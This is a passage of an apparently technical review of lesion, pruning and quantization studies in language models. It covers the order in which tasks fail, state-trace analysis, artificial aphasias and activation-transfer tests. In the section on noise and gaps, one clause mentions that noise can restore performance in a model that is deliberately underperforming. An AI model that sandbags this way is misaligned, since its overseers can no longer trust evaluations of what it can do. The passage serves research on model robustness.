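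At a correlation of 0.904, if task effects follow a bell curve, two kinds of damage would rank about 14% of task pairs in opposite orders, or 17 of the 120 pairs among 16 tasks. Differences between random seeds would cause some of these reversals. Correcting for these differences raises the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.94, which would leave 11% to 13% of pairs reversed.

### What sets the order

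The format effects described earlier also appeared under compression. The exponents for the bare answer, JSON and the double template were 1.4, 2.1 and 6.5 times the exponent for choosing, compared with 1.5, 2.5 and 8 times under random damage. A task effect plus a format effect explained a median of 89% of the variance in the log exponents, so changing the format multiplies every task's exponent by a similar factor and mostly keeps the tasks in the same order.

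Format affected the retained score more than anything else Wang and Bagci varied. For each property, they averaged the score over all damaged conditions and compared the most robust case with the most fragile. The gap was 0.42 for format and 0.33 for task. They could not explain why the double template fails before JSON. Four preregistered attempts to use the undamaged model's confidence to predict the order in which formats fail did not account for it.

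The task effects had rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73 with the answer margin in the eight models, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variance in task effects. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this relationship, since undamaged accuracy predicted the order less well than the margin did in six of seven models. Removing the part of the task effects that margins predict lowered the agreement between models from 0.946 to 0.678, while removing the part that accuracy predicts lowered it only to 0.921.

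In the margin derivation in the section on collapse and decline, the exponent is proportional to the margin raised to the power −β. Wang and Bagci estimated β at 1.95 in the median model, compared with the 2 expected if the strength of the damage grows with the variance of the disturbance. With β = 2, doubling a task's margin divides its exponent by four, so a task that kept 50% of its score would keep 84%. But the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 across models, so doubling the margin could divide the exponent by anything from 1.7 to 8.4. The analysis was exploratory and used data that Wang and Bagci had already seen.

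When a task relies on memory, rarer answers tend to fail first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country appeared together with its capital in a large public collection of training text. Among capitals that the undamaged model knew, those with higher counts survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.38 for a set of written science questions. It was only 0.08 for looking up codes in the prompt, as expected, because the model doesn't have to remember those.

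How often a capital appears in the text predicted survival among equally common countries, but how often a country appears did not predict survival among equally common capitals. Wang and Bagci think this explains why an earlier study found that compression spares knowledge about obscure subjects, since that study grouped questions by the popularity of the subject rather than the answer. They did not test this on the earlier study's data.

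When fact recall fails relative to other tasks therefore depends on which facts are tested. Capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust items in every model, while general knowledge questions from MMLU were more fragile than the average task. Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about whether compression harms knowledge first if one tests famous facts and the other tests obscure ones.

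### Predicting the accuracy that remains

Wang and Bagci also tested whether exponents measured under random damage predict how much accuracy a compressed model keeps. They measured the compressed model on four calibration tasks, estimated a single damage strength h from the results, and predicted the retained score on the other 12 tasks as exp(−n·h).

For example, if h is 0.5, a task with an exponent of 0.5 should keep 78% of its score and a task with an exponent of 2 should keep 37%. Uniform decline would give every task an exponent of 1, so both would keep 61%.

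The exponents predicted accuracy with a median error of 0.110 to 0.118, depending on the compression method, compared with 0.200 to 0.213 for uniform decline. They were more accurate in all 23 combinations of model and method. The error missed the preregistered target of 0.10, but accuracy differs by a median of 0.117 between two seeds of the same random damage at the same dose.

Exponents taken from other model families did almost as well, with errors of 0.117 to 0.125. Someone who compresses a new model can therefore estimate what it will lose without first damaging it at many doses.

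These predictions support a shared order more than they support the rank-one formula. Wang and Bagci also read each task's loss directly from other models with the same score on the calibration tasks, without using any exponents, and the errors were 0.115 to 0.125. Errors of this size are also too large to settle close rankings. If two tasks have predicted accuracies of 70% and 60%, their observed order could easily be reversed.

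### Where the shared order failed

Under GPTQ, tasks failed in almost unrelated orders in different models. The median correlation between models was 0.095, at which two models would rank nearly half of all task pairs in opposite ways. The median was 0.924 under Wanda and 0.927 under SparseGPT. Within each model, the order under GPTQ still correlated with the order under random damage, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.90.

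It isn't clear whether GPTQ damages each model in its own way. Only six pairs of models had enough data, and each model had only three or four settings, each run once. Exponents estimated from so few points may disagree because of noise alone. However, there was also an exception in an exploratory test of simpler two-bit rounding, which agreed well with the random damages in most models but only at 0.22 to 0.42 in Qwen2.5-7B.

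The order also did not hold for long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on step-by-step mathematics, writing code, following instructions and calling functions, under noise and under Wanda. They required at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model to stay within 25 percentile points of their position in the order, but only 10 (62.5%) did. In three of the four models, mathematics was more fragile under Wanda than under noise. Instruction following ranked as fairly robust throughout.

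This failure matters for many published claims, because studies of reasoning usually use this kind of long answer. A finding that mathematics is more fragile than fact recall under pruning may not hold under noise, even in the same model.

Wang and Bagci also tested whether the location of the damage matters. They removed consecutive layers near the end of the network and expected the order in which tasks failed to agree less with the order under noise than the orders under random damage agree with one another. Only three models had enough measurable tasks, fewer than the five they had required. The correlations with noise were −0.04, 0.54 and 0.53, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the random damages. All three were lower, as predicted, so concentrated damage may well produce a different order from the one in the main results, which come from damage spread over most of the network.

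### What a good fit leaves open

If the rank-one form were exact, no two curves would cross. But an average fit of 0.90 over about 50 combinations of task and format is weak evidence about any particular pair of curves. Part of that fit comes from nearly every score falling as the dose rises, which a model of uniform decline would also capture.

The remaining 10% of the variance is enough to allow many crossings that the fit doesn't show. The fit uses −ln c, where c is the retained score. If these values are spread evenly over the fitted range, the typical deviation from the fit is about 0.32, which multiplies or divides the retained score by 1.37. A task with a predicted score of 50% would typically have an observed score between 36% and 69%. At the same dose, a task with an exponent one fifth larger than the first task's should keep 44%, well inside that range. Some of the deviation is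 seed noise and some may come from real differences in curve shape, but the overall fit can't separate the two.

Early crossings are especially hard to see because the fit uses only retained scores between 0.03 and 0.97. A task needed only two doses in that range. In the running example, the range keeps doses from 0.10 to 10 for task A but only 0.50 to 1.6 for task B, so most of B's data would be missing at the light doses where A is clearly more fragile.

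The logarithm also gives much more weight to errors under heavy damage. A fit that predicts 95% when the true score is 90% has an error of 0.05 on the logarithmic scale. Predicting 10% when the true score is 5% gives an error of 0.69, which counts 164 times as much after squaring.

Suppose a researcher tests A and B at doses 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5, and the other tasks in the study imply a damage strength of h(d) = 0.69·d². B keeps 97.1% at the lowest dose, which puts that point just outside the range. The fitted exponents are 0.76 for A and 1.86 for B, so B looks 2.4 times as fragile, even though A scores lower at both 0.5 and 0.75. A single exponent per task cannot represent this crossing.

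Wang and Bagci repeated the analysis with narrower ranges, such as 0.10 to 0.90, and found nearly the same agreement between damages. The result therefore doesn't depend on the extreme points they included, but this check doesn't cover the doses they left out. They also tested mild compression, where models keep at least 85% of their overall ability, and found that the exponents predicted the order of the losses with rank correlations of only 0.55 to 0.65. Small losses are harder to measure, so this doesn't prove that the order differs at low doses, but the evidence for a single order is weakest there.

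Their published data include the model's answer to every question in every condition, so anyone could apply the previous section's test for crossings to particular pairs of tasks.

### Rechecking published rankings

Wang and Bagci audited 20 earlier studies of damaged models and could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of the rankings, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared only tasks with the same answer format.

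Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not all errors are equal*, flipped single bits in running models to imitate hardware faults. The largest drops in accuracy were 5.0 points on writing code and 4.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Guessing earns 50% on yes/no questions, so a model that starts at 80% is only 30 points above chance, and a drop of 4.2 points is 14% of that margin. Wang and Bagci calculated that the two-choice tasks lost 12% to 24% of their above-chance accuracy, while GSM8K, the written mathematics test, lost 3.6%, so the two-choice tasks are clearly more fragile than the mathematics after correcting for chance.

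Li, Ning and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* that storing weights with 3 bits harmed GSM8K more than MMLU. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and correcting for this makes the MMLU loss much larger. For instance, a model that falls from 46% to 38% on MMLU has lost 17% of its accuracy but 38% of its score above 25%.

| Model size | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on MMLU |
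|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 42% | 38% |
| 13 billion | 34% | 17% |
| 70 billion | 14% | 10% |

Mathematics is still the more fragile task at every size, but the gap is large only in the model with 13 billion parameters. The tasks also use different answer formats, so even that gap may reflect the written answer rather than the mathematics.

Comparing answer formats on the same questions can be more informative than correcting for chance. One study of hardware faults reported that generating text was more fragile than choosing an option, but on identical questions, models that wrote out their reasoning were more robust than models that answered directly. Some task rankings stayed the same when the format changed. A study of layer removal found that removing a fifth of the layers cut GSM8K accuracy from 50.0% to 10.6%, while MMLU accuracy held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning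 on that test too.

Wang and Bagci's audit has limits. They read some values from figures, with errors of up to three points, and they read only the pages that report each comparison. They were also checking whether other people's rankings fit an order they themselves had proposed.

### Quantization by type of task

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so using fewer bits is a higher dose. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with four quantization methods on 11 sets of questions. They grouped the questions into commonsense, knowledge and reasoning, and corrected for chance with the same formula as the retained score.

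At 4 bits most models kept over 90% of their score, and at 2 bits the models tested kept less than 9%. Retained scores differed most between types of task at 3 bits. The table gives the retained scores at 3 bits for Qwen3 models of several sizes quantized with GPTQ.

| Parameters | Commonsense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.3% | 15.5% | 20.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 70.2% | 39.0% | 23.5% |
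| 4 billion | 85.2% | 66.3% | 65.7% |
| 8 billion | 89.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| 14 billion | 93.7% | 83.6% | 86.4% |

Commonsense tasks kept the most performance in every row, and also in all 25 combinations of model and method in a wider comparison at 3 bits by Zhou and colleagues. Reasoning tasks kept less than knowledge tasks in 15 of those combinations and more in the other 10. The order of knowledge and reasoning also differed between the two comparisons for Qwen3-8B under GPTQ, which appears in both with slightly different scores.

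This fits Wang and Bagci's mixed GPTQ result fairly well. The same tasks can be robust across models even when the order of the fragile ones differs. The robustness of the commonsense group may reflect answer format rather than common sense, because all five of its tasks are multiple choice, while the other two groups each include a test with written answers. Only the 3-bit setting leaves most models between the ceiling and the floor, so we can't tell from these results whether any curves cross.

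Zhou and colleagues also studied why the same rounding hurts some tasks more. They measured the strength of a layer component's normal output relative to the error that rounding adds, in decibels, and split it into three terms:

signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors and is the same for every task. S measures how strongly a task's activations pass through the original weights, and N measures how strongly they pass through the errors. Of the three datasets compared, GSM8K had the lowest ratio, mainly because its activations line up more closely with the errors.

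The same dose of weight damage can therefore disturb one task more than another, so a task may fail early even if its answer margins are large. This difference need not make the curves cross. S doesn't depend on the number of bits and N changed only slightly with it, so a task like GSM8K would have about the same disadvantage at every dose.

### Lesions to activations

Studies of activation lesions provide little evidence on whether tasks fail in the same order. Many studies set activations to zero, but few do so at several doses across different types of task, and those few mostly aim to make models faster. Fornasiere and colleagues applied dropout and noise at many doses, but they used only two-choice questions.

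In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing tasks. They zeroed increasing shares of the MLP activations in Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen models on nine tasks. For each task, they recorded the largest share they could zero while the model kept 99% of its accuracy. Models generally tolerated more zeroing on tasks where their accuracy before zeroing was higher, but the limits varied widely between tasks.

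These limits are not a fragility ranking. Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed the smallest activations first, which does far less harm than zeroing random ones. If activations follow a bell curve, the smallest half carries only 7% of the sum of squares, whereas a random half carries 50%. Like the 5% criterion of Jin and colleagues, the 99% criterion also doesn't correct for chance.

In *TopK-Guided*, another study of making models faster with a similar design, Agarwalla and Lin (2026) zeroed 30%, 50% and 70% of the activations entering the main weight matrices and tested eight tasks. With one standard method, average accuracy in Llama-2-7B fell from 64.5% to 61.9% and then 50.2%. At 70%, a better choice of activations to zero raised the average to 56.8%. The average combines two-choice questions with written mathematics, so it doesn't show which tasks lost the most.

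*Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) tested several doses of a different lesion, discarding part of the model's cache of attention activations from earlier tokens. Arithmetic accuracy fell from about 0.75 to below 0.5 once the compression ratio dropped under 20%, while world knowledge and common sense were the most robust. The effect also depended strongly on prompt length, so comparing tasks with prompts of different lengths may partly measure the effect of length.

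Several studies rank tasks at a single dose. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that zeroing one critical layer cut mathematics scores by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on trivia questions were 10% to 30%. Jin and colleagues found that trivia recall was the fragile ability, but they compared it with reading and rule learning. Trivia recall could be more fragile than copying an answer and less fragile than working through a mathematics problem.

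Answer length may explain much of the gap between mathematics and trivia, since the mathematics answers are longer. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) found a similar gap when half of the activations in each block of 16 were set to zero. Multiple-choice accuracy was largely preserved, but instruction-following performance fell by about 26%. The proposed reason is that errors accumulate over hundreds of generated tokens.

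*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested pruned models on only the first token of the answer to 200 simple sums, and accuracy still fell, so layer pruning harms arithmetic itself and not just the writing of long solutions. In the audit by Wang and Bagci, however, the accuracy loss on these sums was 70% before retraining and 34% after it, which is within the 24% to 41% range for classification tasks.

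Ranking tasks at a single dose can also repeat the chance problem. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) calls mathematics the most fragile ability because GSM8K scores fell to 0% under nearly every lesion of a whole group of components. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, usually fell by less than 6%. Because scores cannot fall below 0%, only a much weaker lesion could show how early mathematics begins to fail or how it compares with other fragile tasks.

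Even if tasks reliably failed in the same order under random damage, they might fail in a different order under targeted lesions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five random attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B made little difference to most tasks. Zeroing five heads chosen for their effect on GSM8K lowered performance there by 40.6%, but by only 1.0% on a set of general tasks.

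The choice of neurons to lesion can also reverse which ability suffers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-32B answering a question about a rubber band ageing in heat. Zeroing the 5% of neurons most associated with language introduced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, whereas zeroing the 5% most associated with physical reasoning made the physics wrong and left the grammar intact. This is one question at one dose, but no single order of fragility could describe both results.

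## What the curves say about where a computation happens

If a lesion of site X hurts task A more than task B, researchers often conclude that the model computes A at X. Dose-response curves can show that A does lose more, and at which doses. Getting from there to a location takes three further premises:

1. The extra loss comes from removing what X contributes, rather than from the values the lesion puts in its place.
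2. A loses more because it relies on X more than B does, rather than because almost any damage hurts A more.
3. What A relies on at X is A's own computation, rather than something the computation needs, such as a record of the prompt.

Repeating the curves with a different lesion at the same site tests the premise about replacement values. If task A loses more than task B when the activations are replaced with zeros, but not when they are replaced with their means, the extra loss came from the zeros. Li and Janson's results for GPT-2-small are a good reason to run this check every time. Researchers also need to lesion other sites to test whether A relies on X more than B does. Showing that X performs A's computation takes evidence other than the effects of lesions.

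### Lesions of a single site

Lesioning a single site X at many doses gives one curve for each task. Even precise curves can't show that task A relies on X in particular, because there is no other site to compare with X. Suppose that damage anywhere in the model leaves task A with the cube of task B's retained score. A lesion that leaves B with 80% of its original score then leaves A with 51%, whichever site is lesioned. A researcher who took this gap as evidence of location could conclude that A is located at any site in the network.

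Shallice (1988), writing about patients with brain damage, called this problem a resource artefact. Tasks A and B may use the same subsystem, but A may demand more from it. At half its normal capacity, the subsystem may still be good enough for B but not for A. In a language model, the answer margin is a likely source of the difference. Wang and Bagci found a shared order of failure under random damage, which suggests that such differences are common.

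The traditional defence against resource artefacts is a double dissociation, in which one patient does worse on A than on B and another does worse on B than on A. This defence works only if the curves don't cross. In that case, if A simply demanded more from a shared subsystem, no patient should do worse on B than on A. In the running example the curves do cross, because a mild lesion of X hurts A more and a severe lesion of the same site hurts B more, as in the crossover proposed for Alzheimer's disease.

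### Plotting one task against the other

State-trace analysis, which Bamber introduced in 1979, removes dose from the comparison. The researcher lesions at least two sites at several doses and plots each lesion as a point, with accuracy on task A on one axis and accuracy on task B on the other.

Suppose every lesion affects tasks A and B only through one damage variable, h, and more damage never improves either score. If one lesion leaves a lower score on A than another does, it must have the higher h, so it can't leave a higher score on B. If each lesion's score on A is plotted against its score on B, all the points therefore lie on one rising curve, whichever site they come from. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, credit the proof to Dunn and Kirsner (1988). Conversely, a single damage variable could have produced any set of points on one rising curve.

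The formula for the curve comes from solving task A's dose-response curve for the dose and substituting the result into task B's. For the running example, this gives

(1 − cB)/cB = 1.88·[(1 − cA)/cA]⁴

where cA and cB are the retained scores. The table adds a second site, Y, where each dose does 60% as much damage to both tasks as it does at X.

| Dose | A, lesion at X | B, lesion at X | A, lesion at Y | B, lesion at Y |
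|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 97% | 86% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 35% | 68% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4% | 54% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 1% | 43% | 15% |

A single damage variable can explain the scores from all eight lesions, and there is no evidence that either task relies on one site in particular. When the lesions are ordered by A's score (86, 74, 68, 54, 50, 43, 35 and 26%), B's score also falls at every step (100, 97, 92, 50, 35, 15, 4 and 1%), although the points from the two sites alternate. A researcher who tested only dose 1 might place B at X and A at Y, because at that dose the lesion of X hurts B more than A and the lesion of Y hurts A more than B, which looks like a double dissociation.

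Now suppose that lesions of a third site, Z, reduce A as much as lesions of X do, to 74, 50, 35 and 26%, but leave B with 97, 90, 80 and 69%. At dose 0.5 the two sites give the same point. At dose 1 both lesions leave A with 50%, but B keeps 35% after the lesion of X and 90% after the lesion of Z, so no curve that always rises can pass through both points. The clearest evidence is a pair of lesions in which the one that reduces A more reduces B less. Lesioning Z at dose 1.5 leaves A with 35% and B with 80%, while lesioning X at dose 1 leaves A with 50% and B with 35%.

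The method avoids several problems from earlier sections. The doses at two sites can be in different units, since the plot doesn't use dose. The axes can show raw accuracies, even if the tasks have different chance levels or answer formats. Correcting for chance stretches an axis but doesn't change which of two lesions leaves the higher score.

### Noise and gaps in the plot

Noise can make points from one curve look as if they came from two. Suppose each score in the table comes from 200 independent questions, the undamaged model answers every question correctly, and chance accuracy is zero. A's scores of 54% at Y and 50% at X would come out in the wrong order in about one experiment in five. B's scores under the same two lesions differ by 15 points and would almost always stay in order, so when A's scores switched, the tasks would seem to rank the lesions in opposite orders.

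A pair of lesions is therefore evidence against a single curve only if both differences are reliable. For the pair from X and Z above, the differences are about 3 standard errors on A and 10 on B. A researcher who hasn't chosen a pair in advance should test all the points together. One way is to find the single ordering of the lesions, from mildest to most harmful, that best fits both tasks, then use a bootstrap to check whether the remaining misfit is larger than noise would produce.

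A plot with too few points can instead hide a difference between the sites. If the researcher lesions Z only at doses up to 0.5 and X only at doses of 1 or more, every point from Z has higher scores on both tasks than every point from X. If each group rises by itself, a single rising curve can connect any two such groups, so the experiment can't detect a difference between the sites. A pilot should find doses at which lesions to the two sites leave similar scores on one of the tasks.

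Averaging over random seeds can also create a false second curve. Suppose half of the noise patterns at some dose leave A at 74% and B at 97%, and the other half leave A at 50% and B at 35%. Both points lie on the example's curve, but their average, 62% for A and 66% for B, lies 13 points below it. If results vary more across seeds at one site than at the other, the two sites' averages can fall on separate curves even though the individual lesions fall on the same one. Plotting each seed's lesion as its own point is safer, with enough questions to keep the error small.

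Some lesions improve accuracy. For example, noise can restore performance in a model that is deliberately underperforming. A single damage variable can then produce a curve that rises and falls. Ashby and Bamber accept any single continuous curve as consistent with one variable and argue that it need not rise throughout, though they concede that requiring it to do so makes testing much easier. With few points, a bent curve is hard to distinguish from two separate curves, because untested lesions might have filled the gap between them.

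### What a second curve means

If lesions of X and Z give different curves, the effect of damage depends on its location, but this doesn't show that the model computes task A at Z. A lesion of Z might simply push the model towards answering "yes". If most correct answers in task A are "no" and task B needs written answers, accuracy would fall on A but not on B, even if neither task's computation happened at Z.

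Psychologists have disagreed about what the extra dimension proves. Dunn and Kirsner argued that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes. This is a pattern in which scores on two tasks change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij support the inference. But according to Ashby and Bamber's analysis, a single variable can produce the same pattern if increasing it helps one task and first helps, then harms, the other.

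Ashby and Bamber also deny that the number of varying quantities gives the number of processes. Their example is a cannonball, whose flight varies with the speed and angle at which it leaves the cannon. Someone could call the flight one process, because Newton's laws explain all of it. Others could call it two, either speed and direction or vertical and horizontal motion. All of these descriptions fit the same data.

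Simulations also give reason for caution in inferring separate systems from several curves. In *State-trace analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) changed only the learning rate of a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that processes sequences. Their plots showed several curves, although theorists usually treat this network as a single system. A simpler, single-layer network produced only one curve.

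A single curve doesn't show that two tasks share a system either. Ashby and Bamber simulated a model with two separate systems for learning categories and got one rising curve when they varied only one of its parameters. They were responding to work such as *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, in which Stephens, Matzke and Hayes concluded that most of the evidence for two category-learning systems disappears under state-trace analysis. In a transformer, noise added to the residual stream before two separate circuits could damage both in step, so all the lesions would fall on one curve.

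Even a double dissociation that survives these checks need not reflect separate modules. Plaut (1995) damaged a network that read words by way of their meaning. Lesions near the input mainly harmed its reading of abstract words, and lesions of the connections that refined its representation of the meaning mainly harmed its reading of concrete words, although the network had no separate part for either kind of word. Random lesions in either location sometimes had the opposite effect.

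Plaut's network had distinct layers, so its parts could still have specialised to some degree. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* reports double dissociations in a network without such layers. Both networks were tiny compared with language models, and the effects of random lesions may vary less in a larger network. Still, a researcher who compares one lesion at each site could get a double dissociation just from which units were randomly chosen. Comparing many lesions of equal size at each site shows how often that happens.

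### Equating doses between sites

Researchers often want to make a simpler claim, such as that task A depends more on X than on Y. State-trace analysis doesn't test this directly, and comparing the sites at the same nominal dose is misleading. In the table, A keeps 50% after a lesion of X at dose 1 and 68% after a lesion of Y, only because each unit of dose does less damage at Y. The researcher has to equate the doses first, and every method of doing so relies on an assumption.

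One option is to choose doses that disturb the model equally. The researcher can measure the size of the noise relative to the activation at each site, or how much the lesion changes the last layer's activations or the next-token probabilities. This assumes that disturbances of equal size do equal harm to a task that doesn't especially rely on either site. That is doubtful, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the direction of a disturbance can matter far more than its size. The researcher should also measure the disturbance on neutral text, because matching it on task A's prompts may remove part of the effect they are looking for.

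We can also raise the dose at each site until a control task has lost the same share of its score, say 20%, and then compare the losses on A. This accounts for how the rest of the network responds to the lesion, but it assumes that the control task relies equally on both sites. In the example with X and Z, matching the lesions on A leaves B with 35% after one and 90% after the other. B may rely heavily on X, or A may rely heavily on Z, and we can't tell which from the two scores. Testing several unrelated control tasks makes it easier to decide. If the two lesions matched on A also do similar damage to each of these tasks, B is probably the exception.

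A researcher can also compare the chosen lesion with random lesions that remove the same number of weights, heads or units. This controls for the amount removed if the chosen parts and the random ones matter about equally to the network as a whole, but often they don't. Removing a head with a large output disturbs later layers more than removing one with a small output, and removing a complete matrix has a different effect from removing as many weights scattered across the network. The comparison is fairer if the random parts come from the same layer as the chosen ones and have outputs of similar size.

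### Aphasia symptoms in lesioned language models

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of site and dose matters. The researchers borrowed their measure from the study of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. They lesioned five models with about 1 billion parameters each, one weight matrix in one layer at a time. The matrices were the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and the gate, up and down matrices of the MLP. The dose, which they call severity, was the expected share of the matrix's weights they set to zero: 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

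Each lesioned model answered 20 prompts, such as describing a scene or repeating a sentence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked every answer for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition. The outcome for each lesion is therefore a profile of symptom rates instead of an accuracy. Roll and colleagues compared profiles by the Euclidean distance between their symptom rates.

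The average profiles of attention and MLP lesions in the same model and layer, at the same severity, differed by 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7). At full severity they differed by 8.1 points. The 3.7-point difference is small, since raising severity by one level typically changed the profile by the same amount. A classifier trained on the other models correctly identified whether a lesion had hit attention or the MLP only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the site of a single lesion can hardly be inferred from its symptoms.

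Lesions of the same severity differed in dose depending on the matrix. In Gemma-3-1B, a gate matrix has about 27 times as many weights as a key matrix, so the same severity removes about 27 times as many. In small additional tests, MLP lesions changed internal activations about twice as much as key lesions did in Gemma-3-1B, and about ten times as much in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

Roll and colleagues paired 96 MLP lesions in two models with attention lesions from the same layer that changed the next-token probabilities by a similar amount. The profiles in a typical pair were 28 points apart. Matching on the change in the last layer's activations, or on both measures, gave almost the same distance. But two lesions of the same matrix also differ. In a smaller test with ten symptoms, key and MLP lesions at 75% severity were 17 points apart on average, while two random lesions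 of the same matrix were 13.5 points apart. Much of the distance between matched lesions could therefore reflect which weights they happened to remove.

To compare targeted with random lesions, Roll and colleagues lesioned the same kind of matrix in the first 13 of Gemma-3-1B's 26 layers at once, then removed an equal number of random weights. The undamaged model's answers averaged about 27 words.

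| Matrix | Severity | Words, targeted | Words, random | With symptoms, targeted | With symptoms, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 75% | 18.2 | 25.9 | 70% | 80% |
| Key | 100% | 2.9 | 26.9 | 80% | 83% |
| Gate | 75% | 22.1 | 29.1 | 100% | 88% |
| Gate | 100% | 1.0 | 26.5 | 90% | 97% |

The targeted lesions are far more harmful when measured by answer length, but slightly less harmful in three of the four rows when measured by the share of answers with at least one symptom. After the full gate lesion, the model produced only punctuation, so few of the listed language symptoms could apply. The difference in length shows that removing a whole kind of matrix is more harmful than thinning out the network, but it doesn't show what the matrix computes.

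Replacing the removed weights with the matrix's average value instead of zero gave similar results, but this is also a weak check because the average is so close to zero that the two lesions are nearly identical. With row and column averages, which are further from zero, the contrast between key and MLP lesions in the generated text matched the original contrast much less closely.

Roll and colleagues found that semantic and grammatical symptoms were most common after lesions in early layers, while symptoms such as false starts and misformed words peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Lesions in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. A disturbance in an early layer passes through every later one, so the same severity may be a larger effective dose in early layers. The early peak in semantic and grammatical symptoms therefore does not establish that these models handle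 grammar and meaning first. The analysis also scales each symptom separately, so it shows where a symptom peaks but not how common it is.

A lack of symptoms doesn't show that a site is unused either. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, lesions of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Lesioning the gate matrices in several layers at once produced repetition in 41% of answers at a severity of 25%, compared with 2% for key matrices. The larger model can probably compensate for damage to one layer, even one it normally uses.

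### Damage, repair and transfer

Researchers can search for a lesion that produces a particular deficit instead of choosing the site in advance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* does this with attention heads in 11 models. The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They looked for small sets of heads whose removal made the answer resemble Broca's aphasia, with broken grammar, or Wernicke's aphasia, with fluent but incoherent speech. They judged the answers with a classifier trained mainly on patients' transcripts.

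The search often succeeded, but the lesions it found look more like general damage to language than like separate deficits in grammar and meaning, each with its own location. The lesions for the two types shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, about three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median correlation of 0.93.

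The lesions' effects on new prompts were the clearest evidence against a specific location. Nearly all the lesions harmed the models' answers to these prompts, but the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. If the heads in a Broca-like lesion performed a grammatical computation, removing them should have broken grammar in other answers too. The search seems to have found sets of heads whose removal produced the desired symptom in one text.

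To strengthen the case for a site, researchers restore the original activation of a lesioned part and check whether the deficit disappears. Such a repair is convincing only if the model performs the task normally again. In this study, restoring a single head removed the intended deficit for a median of 83% of the heads in a lesion, but the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled machine output and only 13% as normal speech. Removing a random direction from the activations also removed the intended deficit in 50 or 51 of the 54 successful lesions.

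Even a successful repair may show only that a site carries something the task needs. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of short problem (arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times) and fact questions as a control. Quirke looked for sets of up to five attention heads that, when zeroed, harmed one kind of problem more than any other. A clearly selective set turned up in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and problem type, so at least one model had selective sets for five or more of the six types. A single damage variable could explain this only if each of those types were the most fragile at some level of damage, which seems unlikely, so the sites appear to matter in different ways.

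Quirke then asked whether the heads perform the computation. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five heads reduced the probability of the correct answer to time problems by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for any other type of problem. Restoring the most important head while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also generally identify the type of problem from the output of the selected heads. By the usual standards, this head looks like a place where the model computes times.

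To test that reading, Quirke copied the head's activation from a time-addition problem into a matched time-subtraction problem. If the activation carried the instruction to add, the model should have switched to addition. The addition answer did become about 3.3 times as probable, but it became 3.8 times as probable when the copied activation came from another subtraction problem. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt that the time calculation needs but that doesn't specify which calculation to do. It is also in the model's first layer, where attention can use only the token embeddings.

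Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and no head transferred a computation cleanly. The method did detect transferable states elsewhere, including some that earlier researchers had found. But in small networks trained for the purpose, it recovered a state that could override the prompt's instruction in only one of three training runs. A failed transfer is therefore good evidence against a particular claim about a particular head, but the model may still hold the computation in a form that spans several components or doesn't work when moved to another prompt.
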